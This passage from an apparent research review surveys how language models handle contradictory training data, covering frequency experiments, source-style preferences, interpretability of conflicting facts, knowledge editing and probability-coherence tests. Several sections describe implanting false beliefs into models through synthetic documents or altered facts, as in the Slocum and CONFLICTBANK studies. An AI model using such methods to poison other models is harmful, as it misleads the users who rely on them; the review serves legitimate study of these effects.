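Errors can also vary in a way the model can predict, a case between random errors and a single rule. Krestnikov tested this with larger networks and about 17 possible wrong answers per problem. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had a share of 54.9% when the wrong answers in the corpus were selected at random. The share fell to 43.4% with a corpus in which one visible digit of the problem determined the wrong answer. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

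The correct answer still got 65.1% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. By rough arithmetic, the correct answer's 43.4% of the total probability leaves about a quarter for that wrong answer and a third for errors that the digit did not select. The model may have moved towards the false system, or its answers to multiplication problems may just have been less certain. Krestnikov cannot tell which, partly because the two corpora contained different problems.

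Frequency had a strong effect when the errors followed one rule. When the training text had equal numbers of correct and false solutions, the smallest model ranked the false one higher in 53% of pairs. This rose to 72% when 60% of the solutions were false, 85% at 70% and 90% at 80%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there is only one false solution to compare with the correct one. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would rank the false solution first in every pair once false solutions were the majority, so the small models followed the majority imperfectly.

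Random errors had less effect than their numbers would suggest, but the correct solution's share still fell as errors were added. With one, two or four different wrong solutions for each correct one, frequency matching would give the correct solution 50%, 33% and 20%. The 86-million-parameter models gave it 56%, 45% and 36%.

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of his paper. One was that the preference for correct answers over random errors appears at every model size. Another was that models favour a coherent false rule over the truth, but the apparent preference was an effect of text length. The third was that longer false rules do worse. His main evidence for this was that pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when he replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem. The aggregate share stayed at 48%, so the rise came only from splitting the errors.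 Other studies that change the number of wrong versions and report only pair accuracy have the same problem.

### Formal style, good spelling and the majority

The mathematical corpora used the same style for correct and wrong solutions. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead varied the style and kept the number of texts for each version equal. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two incompatible versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Each version appeared in five biographies, written in a different style from the five for the other version. The researchers then trained LLaMA-2-7B, an existing model with 7 billion parameters, on these texts and checked which version of each fact it gave the higher probability.

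The newspaper version ranked higher than the novel version for 63.9% of facts, and higher than the social media version for 60.7%. Scientific reports had a similar advantage and ranked almost equally with newspapers. Versions from correctly spelled biographies ranked higher than those from misspelled ones for 59.5% of facts. The effect varied widely by type of fact. Newspapers ranked higher than novels for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers.

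Krestnikov's objection to pairwise comparisons doesn't apply here, because each style offered only one version of a fact. But the score counts a lead of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1, so it doesn't show how often a user would get each version.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model was merely matching the style of the question to the style of the source by wording questions like a novel. The model still favored the newspaper's version over the novel's for 64.8% of facts. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in three other models, two of them Chinese, and grew with model size in the Pythia family.

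Li and colleagues propose that language models favour newspapers because pretraining teaches them which features go along with agreement between texts. If newspapers usually agree with other texts and novels often don't, a newspaper style helps to predict what the other texts contain. They tested this with made-up newspaper names, which could have no reputation from pretraining. For one set of invented people, most of the additional biographies agreed with newspapers from group A and few with those from group B. Each person in a second set had just one biography from each group, and the two contradicted each other. The model tended to favour group A's version, although both were equally common. When the additional biographies had supported both groups equally, the preference for group A's version was close to 50%.

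The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the additional biographies supported both equally, and reversed it when nine in ten supported the novels.

The majority of texts can therefore affect a model's answer even to a question they don't address. If the county archive agreed with most other texts about a hundred other bridges, the model might favor the archive's date for the Dunmarrow Bridge, even though the guidebook's date was just as common. The result that an ideal model copies frequencies doesn't rule this out, since a neutrally worded question may not occur in the corpus.

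### Whether models learn which sources are reliable

A year earlier, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had distinguished sources by random tags instead of style. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" was the tag and the statement meant that xyz was Cleopatra. They also trained it on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the statements with one tag ("What did xyz do?" "Queen") and never fitted the statements with the other.

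In a second stage, the model was trained on new statements, each with one of the two tags, but on no questions or answers about the new aliases. It later answered questions about those aliases better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The model had learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well, so the difference did not come from memorising one kind better. The model made more use of statements from the source that had been accurate in the first stage.

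This can also help a reliable source's mistakes to spread. When the researchers made the reliable tag right for 95% of aliases and the other tag wrong for 95%, the model relied more on wrong statements with the reliable tag than on correct statements with the other tag. In one test, the model learned statements with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. The effect depended on word order and was weak in a small network they trained from scratch. In the Pythia family, it first became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size.

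Later work with a much larger model found that a source's reputation had little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 artificial documents that supported a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, along with as many ordinary web pages. They rewrote the documents to attribute their content to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones or to none. The attribution made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. The model adopted the claim more when the documents stated it directly and agreed with one another about the details. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect in some tests, which fits the preference for formal text, although the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

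The two experiments are compatible. Krasheninnikov's tags were the only clue to which statements were reliable, and the model had just seen thousands of examples of what each tag meant. In Slocum's documents, every source supported the same claim, so there were no contradictions to resolve. Neither shows what happens when a famous institution and an unknown blog contradict each other in the same pretraining corpus.

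Slocum's results are also hard to explain by the number of texts alone. The pretraining corpus must contain many recipes that use 350°F, yet 2,000 to 10,000 new documents were typically enough to change the model's answers about a claim. Recent, concentrated training evidently affects answers more than the same number of texts scattered through pretraining. The new belief did not always replace the old one. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text containing it.

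Ordinary training documents often have no source label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) added each document's web address to the start of its text when training models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and this improved their performance. A test that replaced the addresses with meaningless codes showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents from the same source. The experiment did not test contradictions, but a model would need such grouping to learn that one site is right more often than another.

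In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. This supports Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that a model can learn to recognise a truthful group of sources. However, this kind of learning requires a corpus in which errors cluster together, so it would not help a model detect one wrong date in an otherwise reliable newspaper.

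### Adding conflicts to a trained model

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, worked with real facts on a larger scale. They altered facts from the database Wikidata and had a language model write encyclopaedia entries, news stories and book passages, some supporting the original facts and others the altered ones. They then continued pretraining three existing models on different mixtures of original and conflicting text, with about a billion tokens per mixture. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly before this training.

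When a third of the new text was conflicting, the rate of original answers fell by 41.5% in a Llama model and 37.6% in Mistral-7B, and it fell further with more conflicting text. The drop is surprisingly large, because a model that gave the better-supported version of each fact should have kept the original answer whenever two-thirds of the texts supported it. But the one-third share is for the whole mixture, and the share for an individual fact may have been different.

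Many of the altered statements were also compatible with the originals. Some were plain misinformation, but others gave a different fact for a future date or described another person with the same name. For example, it can be true both that Elon Musk runs Tesla and that he will run Google in 2035. A model that no longer gives the original answer after training on both has confused two compatible statements. The published figure averages over all three kinds, so it does not show how much of the loss came from real contradictions.

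The models returned to their original answers when the researchers placed a text supporting the original fact before the question, however much conflicting text they had trained on. Retrieval can therefore hide a contradiction that a model learned in training, if the retrieved text is correct. Su and colleagues separately tested twelve existing models. When they supplied only a text that contradicted a model's memory, the models followed the text more often than not. When they added a second text that agreed with the memory, the models mostly kept their original answer. The order of the texts also affected the answers. With the contradictory text last, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 kept to its memory in 56% of the cases where it chose one of the two answers, and the 70-billion version in 39%.

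### From synthetic corpora to production models

The largest model that any of these researchers trained from scratch on contradictions had 3.08 billion parameters and was trained for less than half of one pass through its corpus. Production models are far larger and are trained on far more text, and the trends with model size do not establish how contradictions affect them. The preference for formal text and the effect of source tags both grew with model size, but the advantage of correct answers over random errors stayed at about 55% to 57% between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

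The experiments with larger models all added the contradictions after pretraining. This gives the added texts an advantage that a misprint in the middle of an ordinary corpus would not have. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test their explanation during pretraining, when the preference for newspapers supposedly arises.

The best measurements are also difficult to make in natural language. Krestnikov's aggregate share requires a complete list of possible errors. He tried to compile one for Wikipedia paragraphs that contain a single name, and found about 2,800 possible replacements for each. Even a model that had read only the original paragraphs gave the correct name 5.6% of the total, because it spread the rest over so many alternatives. When a paragraph contained several names, he could not list the alternatives. The 59% result therefore has no equivalent outside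 mathematics for the random errors common in a real corpus.

Betz and Richardson's artificial language has no negation, no "all" or "some", and no sentence longer than two names and a relation. They note that finding out whether voting explains the contradictions of large models would require examining natural-language models together with their training data.

Removing the contradictions from the training texts would be a more direct test. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) does this on a small scale to study how a network stores two conflicting versions of the same biography. It uses a corpus with conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, and a second version of that corpus that keeps only one biography from each conflicting pair. For a production model, someone would first have to find the contradictions among trillions of tokens and decide which side of each to delete.

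## Inside the network: where contradictory facts are held

If a model gives 1931 for the Dunmarrow Bridge on some runs and 1932 on others, its parameters may store both dates, or training on one date may have partly erased the other. The difference matters when correcting a model, because a date that training has only suppressed may return when a user rewords the question. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from output probabilities, including Krestnikov's aggregate share, so they examine the network's intermediate calculations and alter them.

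### How to read and replace activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48. Each layer adds to a long list of numbers for every token, and the last token's final list determines the probabilities for the next token. These numbers, called activations, differ from one input to the next, unlike the network's parameters. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately.

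A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a statement from the model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements labelled true or false, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. High accuracy on new statements means that the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

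A related method, the logit lens, needs no training. It takes the activations from an intermediate layer and puts them through the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into token probabilities. For the bridge, this would show whether 1931 or 1932 has the higher probability after each layer, though the results are less reliable for early layers.

Activation patching goes further and changes the calculation. For the bridge, it would work like this:

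1. Run the model on a sentence about another bridge, which every text dates to 1931, and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Dunmarrow Bridge opened in", to which it answers 1932.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones and let the later layers continue from there.

If the answer changes to 1931, the activations at that layer can determine the answer. However, the saved activations may have supplied that date, so the change doesn't show that the model had stored it for the Dunmarrow Bridge. Ablation avoids this problem because the researcher sets a component's output to zero, which adds no information from elsewhere. If the answer becomes 1931 when the components that make 1932 more likely are ablated, the model presumably had its own way of producing 1931.

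### Two biographies of the same person

*Where Knowledge Collides* applies these methods to models trained on its corpus of 2,000 invented people, half of whom have a second biography that gives a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one text and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The researchers continued pretraining four models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on this corpus. They also trained a copy of each model on a version of the corpus without the second biographies.

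With greedy decoding, each conflicted model gave the second biography's version for about half of the 1,000 people who had two. In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed that uncertainty about the next token fell at the same rate in the conflicted model and its conflict-free twin until layer 40. After that, it kept falling in the conflict-free twin but rose in the conflicted model as a competing answer gained probability. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

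For each person about whom a conflicted model gave the second version, the researchers then patched in activations from the model's twin, which had seen only the first version. They patched either a single layer or the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the second version. They repeated the procedure with passages about real facts, half of which had been altered to contain a false answer. The table shows how often the answer switched to the first version.

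| Model | Best layer, invented people | Best layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 68.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 97.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 92.1% | 35.4% |

The best layer was always among the last few. On real facts, patching the selected heads worked better than patching the same number of random ones. The researchers also checked whether the twins differed only because the conflicted corpus mentioned the universities and employers more often. They reassigned the details from the deleted biographies to new invented people and trained more twins of GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B on the resulting corpus. Patching from these twins gave almost the same figures.

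The patched activations came from a model that had learned only the first version, so these results show where the answer can be changed, but not whether the conflicted model still stored both versions. The ablations are better evidence that it did. Switching off the heads that supported only the second version restored the first for 67% of the invented people in GPT-2 XL and for 82% to 99% in the other models. On real facts, the same ablation worked in only 20% to 51% of cases. The models therefore usually keep both versions, at least for newly learned facts about invented people.

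The researchers suggest that separate circuits (groups of connected components) retrieve the two versions, and that the prompt determines which has the stronger signal. This would explain why rewording a question can change the answer. To look for a shared circuit that handles all conflicts, they patched the attention heads that mattered in at least half of the cases. This changed between 5% and 52% of answers about invented people and between 3% and 29% of those about real facts. They consider the result suggestive, since a finer search might still find a shared circuit. They left out the MLPs, which earlier research had linked to factual recall, so the heads may only pass on facts stored elsewhere.

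### Facts that change over time

The real facts in that experiment came from DYNAMICQA, a 2024 dataset. Marjanović and colleagues used it to test the prediction that competing versions of a fact spread a model's probability over several answers. They didn't have access to the pretraining texts, so they used the number of edits to a fact's Wikidata entry as a sign that the fact had changed, and reversed edits to controversial Wikipedia articles as a sign that it was disputed.

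Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from three chat models with about 7 billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread across those groups. The results only partly fit the prediction. Answers about changing facts varied more than answers about static ones in Mistral and Qwen2, but slightly less in Llama 2. Disputed facts produced more variation than static ones in Llama 2 and Mistral, but not in Qwen2. Without a supporting passage, no model answered more than about 13% of the static questions correctly, so missing knowledge probably caused much of the variation.

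Passages swayed the models less often on changing facts than on static ones, although one might expect a model with several competing answers to be easier to sway with a passage that supports one of them. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for static facts but only 61% for changing ones, and the other two models showed similar gaps. The spread of a model's answers hardly predicted how far a passage would shift them. Changing facts may also differ from static ones in other ways, and the tests examined only the output, so it is unclear whether stored rival answers caused the resistance.

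### Training on false versions of known facts

The two biographies of each invented person were part of the same training run, whereas a model that reads misinformation after pretraining has usually learned the correct fact first. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied this case by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts. Each fact had one false alternative. For the fact that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal, the alternative was the tiger. The texts ranged in style from encyclopaedia entries to social media posts.

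When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the texts were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Typically, 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. With 10% false texts, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% correct and 8% false answers, so about one in nine of the answers that matched either version was false. That is close to the 10% share of false texts, although the count mixes many facts and question formats.

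Preferences often stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then flipped abruptly. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the logit lens showed the false answers overtaking the correct ones mainly from layer 25 onwards, though the layer varied by fact. On the cheetah question, the correct answer led until about layer 28. When the false answer to a question about the zebra was "okapi", it took the lead as early as layer 9.

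The researchers also patched activations from a clean version of the model into the corrupted one. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best near the final layers.

Churina and colleagues conclude that the false texts overwrote the facts. Yet in their appendix they suggest that the late flip reflects damage to how the model selects an answer, and that the stored knowledge may be intact. The evidence doesn't establish which explanation is right. The patched activations came from the clean model, so they could have supplied the correct answer themselves. The middle layers also provide little evidence, because on average they didn't clearly favour either answer, even early in training.

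The researchers also asked the models to justify the false answers, and they offer the responses as further evidence of overwriting. One model wrote that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains four protons. But the prompt had already given 4 as the answer, and a model can plausibly justify a false answer while still storing the correct one.

### Suppressed or erased

Knowledge editing, in which researchers change a particular fact without retraining the whole model, provides clearer evidence that the original fact survives. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, alter the parameters of one layer or a few neighbouring ones. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that these methods work by injecting an amplified signal. Attention heads in later layers respond to the signal by suppressing the original fact, while the MLPs continue to encode it. Masking the signal can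 restore the original answer.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a way to recover old facts without changing the edited parameters. The researchers learned a signal that steers the model towards its original answer when added to the input. Across three models and five editing methods, the signal recovered the original answers for 80% of the edited facts that had not been used to learn it. The signal could hardly have contained those answers, so they must have survived somewhere in the network.

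An updated model can also give an outdated answer when a question is simply reworded. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tests this in Qwen3-4B. After an update with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, the model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of the reworded questions in one dataset. The paper's proposed method reduced this to 1.3%.

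These results may not carry over to training on many documents, which can change a network more widely than a targeted edit. Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that the edits produced only patchy changes, while models trained on documents generally kept repeating the false claim when challenged. When these models were told that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense, they gave only slightly fewer false answers. If the original fact was still stored, this instruction rarely retrieved it.

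If both versions survive, a model would also need a way to tell which one is newer. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found a possible basis for this. They trained a small Llama model on six datasets in turn, each about different people under invented aliases. Linear probes could tell people in the first dataset from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to train the probe. When the researchers mixed all the data from the start, accuracy fell to 50%, as expected if the probes were detecting training order. With extra training, the model could also report when it had learned an alias, with about 80% accuracy. But the datasets did not contain contradictory facts about the same person, so the experiment does not show whether a model would prefer the newer version.

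### What a truth probe cannot establish

A model may still store a fact that a truth probe classifies as false, so this result does not show that training has overwritten the fact. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on general knowledge and applied them to models trained on false documents. Except for the most implausible claims, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Much the same happened when the researchers merely asserted the false claim in the prompt. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, so in that case the original fact was certainly still stored, and the model often returned to it when challenged.

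The probe may therefore detect what is true according to the current text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes how a probe can pick up an assessment of truth from a perspective other than the model's own.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and tested them on subjects not used in training. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. A successful probe does not show that the model disbelieves the claim, because the artificial documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected a trace of that style.

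A probe can succeed by memorising the label for each word. To check for this, researchers assign random labels to words and test whether the probe learns them as well as the real ones (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026).

A single scale from false to true may also be too simple. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. Models also seem to represent impossible statements differently from ordinary falsehoods. In an exploratory 2026 test of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a truth probe separated impossible statements from true ones but not from ordinary falsehoods. A separate probe for impossibility perfectly separated the two kinds of falsehood on topics left out of its training. The test covered only 15 topics and one small model. When asked directly, the same model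 labelled 12 of 15 ordinary falsehoods as contradictions, so its answers did not reflect the distinction that the probe found in its activations.

Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the answers change. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe into smaller components, called features, and switched off different sets of them. The features that most closely matched the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. If a probe read 1931 from a model's activations while the model answered 1932, this would therefore not show that 1931 plays any part in the model's answers.

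## Tests of finished models with logically linked questions

Probes and patching require access to a network's activations, which the makers of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. But anyone can question a finished model and check whether its answers to linked questions are consistent. The check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it also works for questions that nobody can answer yet. Andrews and Sarkar applied it to forecasts of share returns ten years ahead.

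### A guaranteed loss

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "The Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1931" and 0.60 to its negation. In the betting test, tickets on both statements cost 1.30 in total and return exactly 1, whichever statement is true. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses these two probabilities as its example of a guaranteed loss.

If the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the seller loses instead. At prices of 0.11 and 0.42, a buyer gets both tickets for 0.53 and is certain to collect 1.

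Inconsistent probabilities matter even when no one is betting. If a model gives both "opened in 1931" and "did not open in 1931" a probability above 50%, a program that acts on any statement above that threshold would accept both. What it did next would depend on which of the two its programmer had it ask about.

### Ten questions about one text

Li and colleagues used 160 texts. Each text has three possible labels, and exactly one applies. For 100 of the texts, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). Each of the other 60 contains a medical research question and passages that may support a yes, support a no or leave the question open. People often disagree about the labels. One text pairs a sentence about screening for substance abuse in emergency departments with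 the statement that screening has no impact on prevention. Of 100 annotators, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment.

For each of the three labels, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once which label applied, for a total of ten questions per text. Across all texts, this gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. They sent each question in a separate request to two systems. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model, and the researchers took its probabilities both from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of its answer and from figures it wrote when asked.

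| System | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 of 480 | 1 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 of 480 | 196 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities | 0.122 | 47 of 480 | 10 of 480 |

Jev's answers vary slightly when a question is repeated, so even a coherent system's probabilities might not total exactly 1. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated that this variation alone would produce a violation of 0.013, about a fifth of what they measured. The corresponding figure for Qwen's token probabilities was 0.006. Random variation therefore doesn't fully explain either system's incoherence.

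The size and direction of Qwen's incoherence depend on how the tester reads its probabilities, even though both readings come from the same parameters. Its token probabilities for a statement and its negation usually add up to less than 1. For the label "entailment", they averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation, the prices in the second betting example. Its written probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 on average.

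Qwen seems to assign too little probability to statements that cover two of the three labels, however they are worded. Double negatives such as "not contradiction" don't seem to be the cause, because the average violation for Qwen's token probabilities rose to 0.385 when the researchers left out the labels that produce them. Replacing "not neutral" with "either entailment or contradiction" didn't reduce the violations either.

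Jev has a different fault. Exactly one of three labels applies to each text, so the probabilities Jev gives when asked about each label separately should add up to 1. They add up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. When Jev is asked which of the three labels applies, its probabilities always add up to 1, so a developer who tested only that format would miss the fault. Jev's probability for the same label on the same text differs by nine percentage points on average between the two formats.

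If disagreement between authors caused these violations, they should be larger for texts on which people disagree. The violations in Qwen's token probabilities followed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.45 between their size and the spread of the annotators' labels. For Jev, the correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Jev's violations depended instead on its confidence, averaging 0.142 when it gave a label a probability between 30% and 70%, and 0.018 when that probability was at most 10% or at least 90%.

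The test may partly measure sensitivity to wording. Jev's probabilities for equivalent questions, such as "not neutral" and "either entailment or contradiction", differed by 0.060 on average. That is about as far as the probabilities in its negation pairs were from summing to 1, and the researchers had no ordinary paraphrases for comparison. A perfect score alone would also not show that a system had used the texts, since one that gave every single label 1/3 and every pair of labels 2/3 would pass all the tests.

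### Newer models and visible answers

Li and colleagues switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, and they warn that larger or reasoning models may be more coherent. As an example, they cite a finding that GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfies the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) report this finding in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They gave the model a survey in which Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, had estimated the chances that Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states, alone and in combination. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time playing a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant.

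The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people.

The set-up made this rule easy to follow. To imitate human memory, Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 had all the earlier ones each time. If it had already given Trump 55% in Ohio, it only had to subtract that from 100 for Biden. The questions also contained no negations, because they used "Biden wins" instead of "Trump does not win".

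The remaining 72 questions concerned two states at once. By the eighth of these, GPT-5's memory no longer included any of its answers about single states. The model rated 18.8% of the "and" combinations as more probable than one of their parts, for example giving a higher probability to Trump winning both Ohio and Missouri than to his winning Ohio. People made this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, in 58.5% of cases. GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible outcomes in two states still added up to almost exactly 1. The questions about these four outcomes were in the same block, so some of the earlier answers may still have been in memory. The researchers did not vary the length of the memory to measure its effect.

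Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked 14 questions about the next day, each in a new session. The questions included whether the return would fall in a certain range, outside it, or in either of two ranges. One set of answers gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but 81.67% for the two combined. Across 100 combinations of share and date, the profit a bettor could guarantee from such inconsistencies averaged 0.2% of the stake against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, and 19.9% against Mistral Small 3.2.

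The other models had averages between these two. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were among them, so despite being much newer, they were no more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. Forecast accuracy varied far less than coherence, but the models ranked similarly on both, with a correlation of 0.91.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. A user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% increased it most, but mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% or having had coffee also had an effect. Random sampling explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

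When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one request, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. This fits the prediction from author selection that a model should contradict itself less within a conversation than between conversations, although the model may just have checked its sums. Jev became no more coherent when Li and colleagues put all ten of their questions in one request. Jev's architecture is not public, so it is unclear whether it can use one answer to work out the next.

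### Putting twenty people in order

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for cycles like the one among places A, B and C by asking models to compare the birth dates of 20 historical figures, two at a time and in both orders. They did the same with the release dates of artworks and the positions of American cities and states. For each set of items, they used an approximate method to find the order that best fitted the answers, then counted the answers that clashed with that order. The score is the number of clashes as a percentage of the largest number possible. A model that always answered "before" would score 100%, because it would put each item both before and after every other.

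In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a contradictory description of an invented map and asked them either to work out how two places were related or to point out the contradiction.

| Model | Inconsistency, earlier figures | Inconsistency, recent figures | Contradictory maps recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 3.7% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 36.8% | 14.5% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 58.4% |
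| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.5% | 4.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 1.1% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9% | 27.0% | 9.5% |

Most of these models contradicted themselves far more about earlier figures, such as the Norman writer Wace, than about recent ones such as Steve Jobs. Poor recall of rare facts would explain this, but so would disagreement between texts, since sources often give different dates for medieval births.

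Other contradictions came from errors in comparing numbers rather than from what the models had learned about the world. Many models made mistakes when comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. Qwen2-7B scored 84% for inconsistency on the east–west positions of cities but only 18% on north–south positions. After Lin and colleagues trained this model on the dates and coordinates themselves, it recalled more of them correctly, but its comparisons between them contradicted each other more often.

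GPT-4o was among the most consistent models on recent figures, yet it recognised only 15% of the contradictory maps. A model evidently can give consistent answers and still be poor at noticing contradictions in someone else's text. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did best on the maps, although DeepSeek-R1 missed about four in ten. Every description in this test was contradictory, so a model that called everything inconsistent would have scored 100%.

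These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Lin and colleagues worked in English, as did Li, Andrews and their co-authors. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that puts Wace before another writer in English would do the same in French, where it may have learned from different texts.

### Whether models act on their stated probabilities

A model might give coherent probabilities that are unrelated to what it does. If it gives a patient a 5% chance of having a disease but recommends treatment as if the disease were almost certain, the 5% does little to help a doctor understand the recommendation.

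Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested how models revise their probabilities and whether they bet accordingly. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that the Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1931, and considers a newly found letter three times as likely to exist if the bridge opened that year as if it did not. The letter should raise the probability to 0.6 × 3 / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4), or 82%. In the tests, the gap between a model's stated revised probability and the correct one averaged up to 30%. When the models traded on a betting market, they often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. These failures also occurred in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the same tasks.

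Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their medical decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked how probable a certain condition was. In a separate session, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They did not assume how much weight the model gave to each kind of mistake, since a cautious doctor and a bold one can rationally act differently on the same 30% probability.

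The stated probability should still account for all the information the model's decision carries about whether the patient is ill. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the other 80, the decisions used information that the stated probability left out. As the stated probability rises, the model should also become more likely to diagnose the disease, or at least no less likely.

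The researchers ran GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, which gave 16 combinations of model and medical task. All 16 failed the first requirement, but most of the failures were small. Predicting the illness from the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error by 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% or 6% for the others. Only Llama, on the task about feverish children, clearly violated the second requirement. Yamin and colleagues separately measured whether the probabilities were coherent, and a good result on these tests did not guarantee that they were.

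Failing the first requirement is not conclusive, because the figure a model states could vary at random around a steadier estimate that guides its decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this by treating the belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

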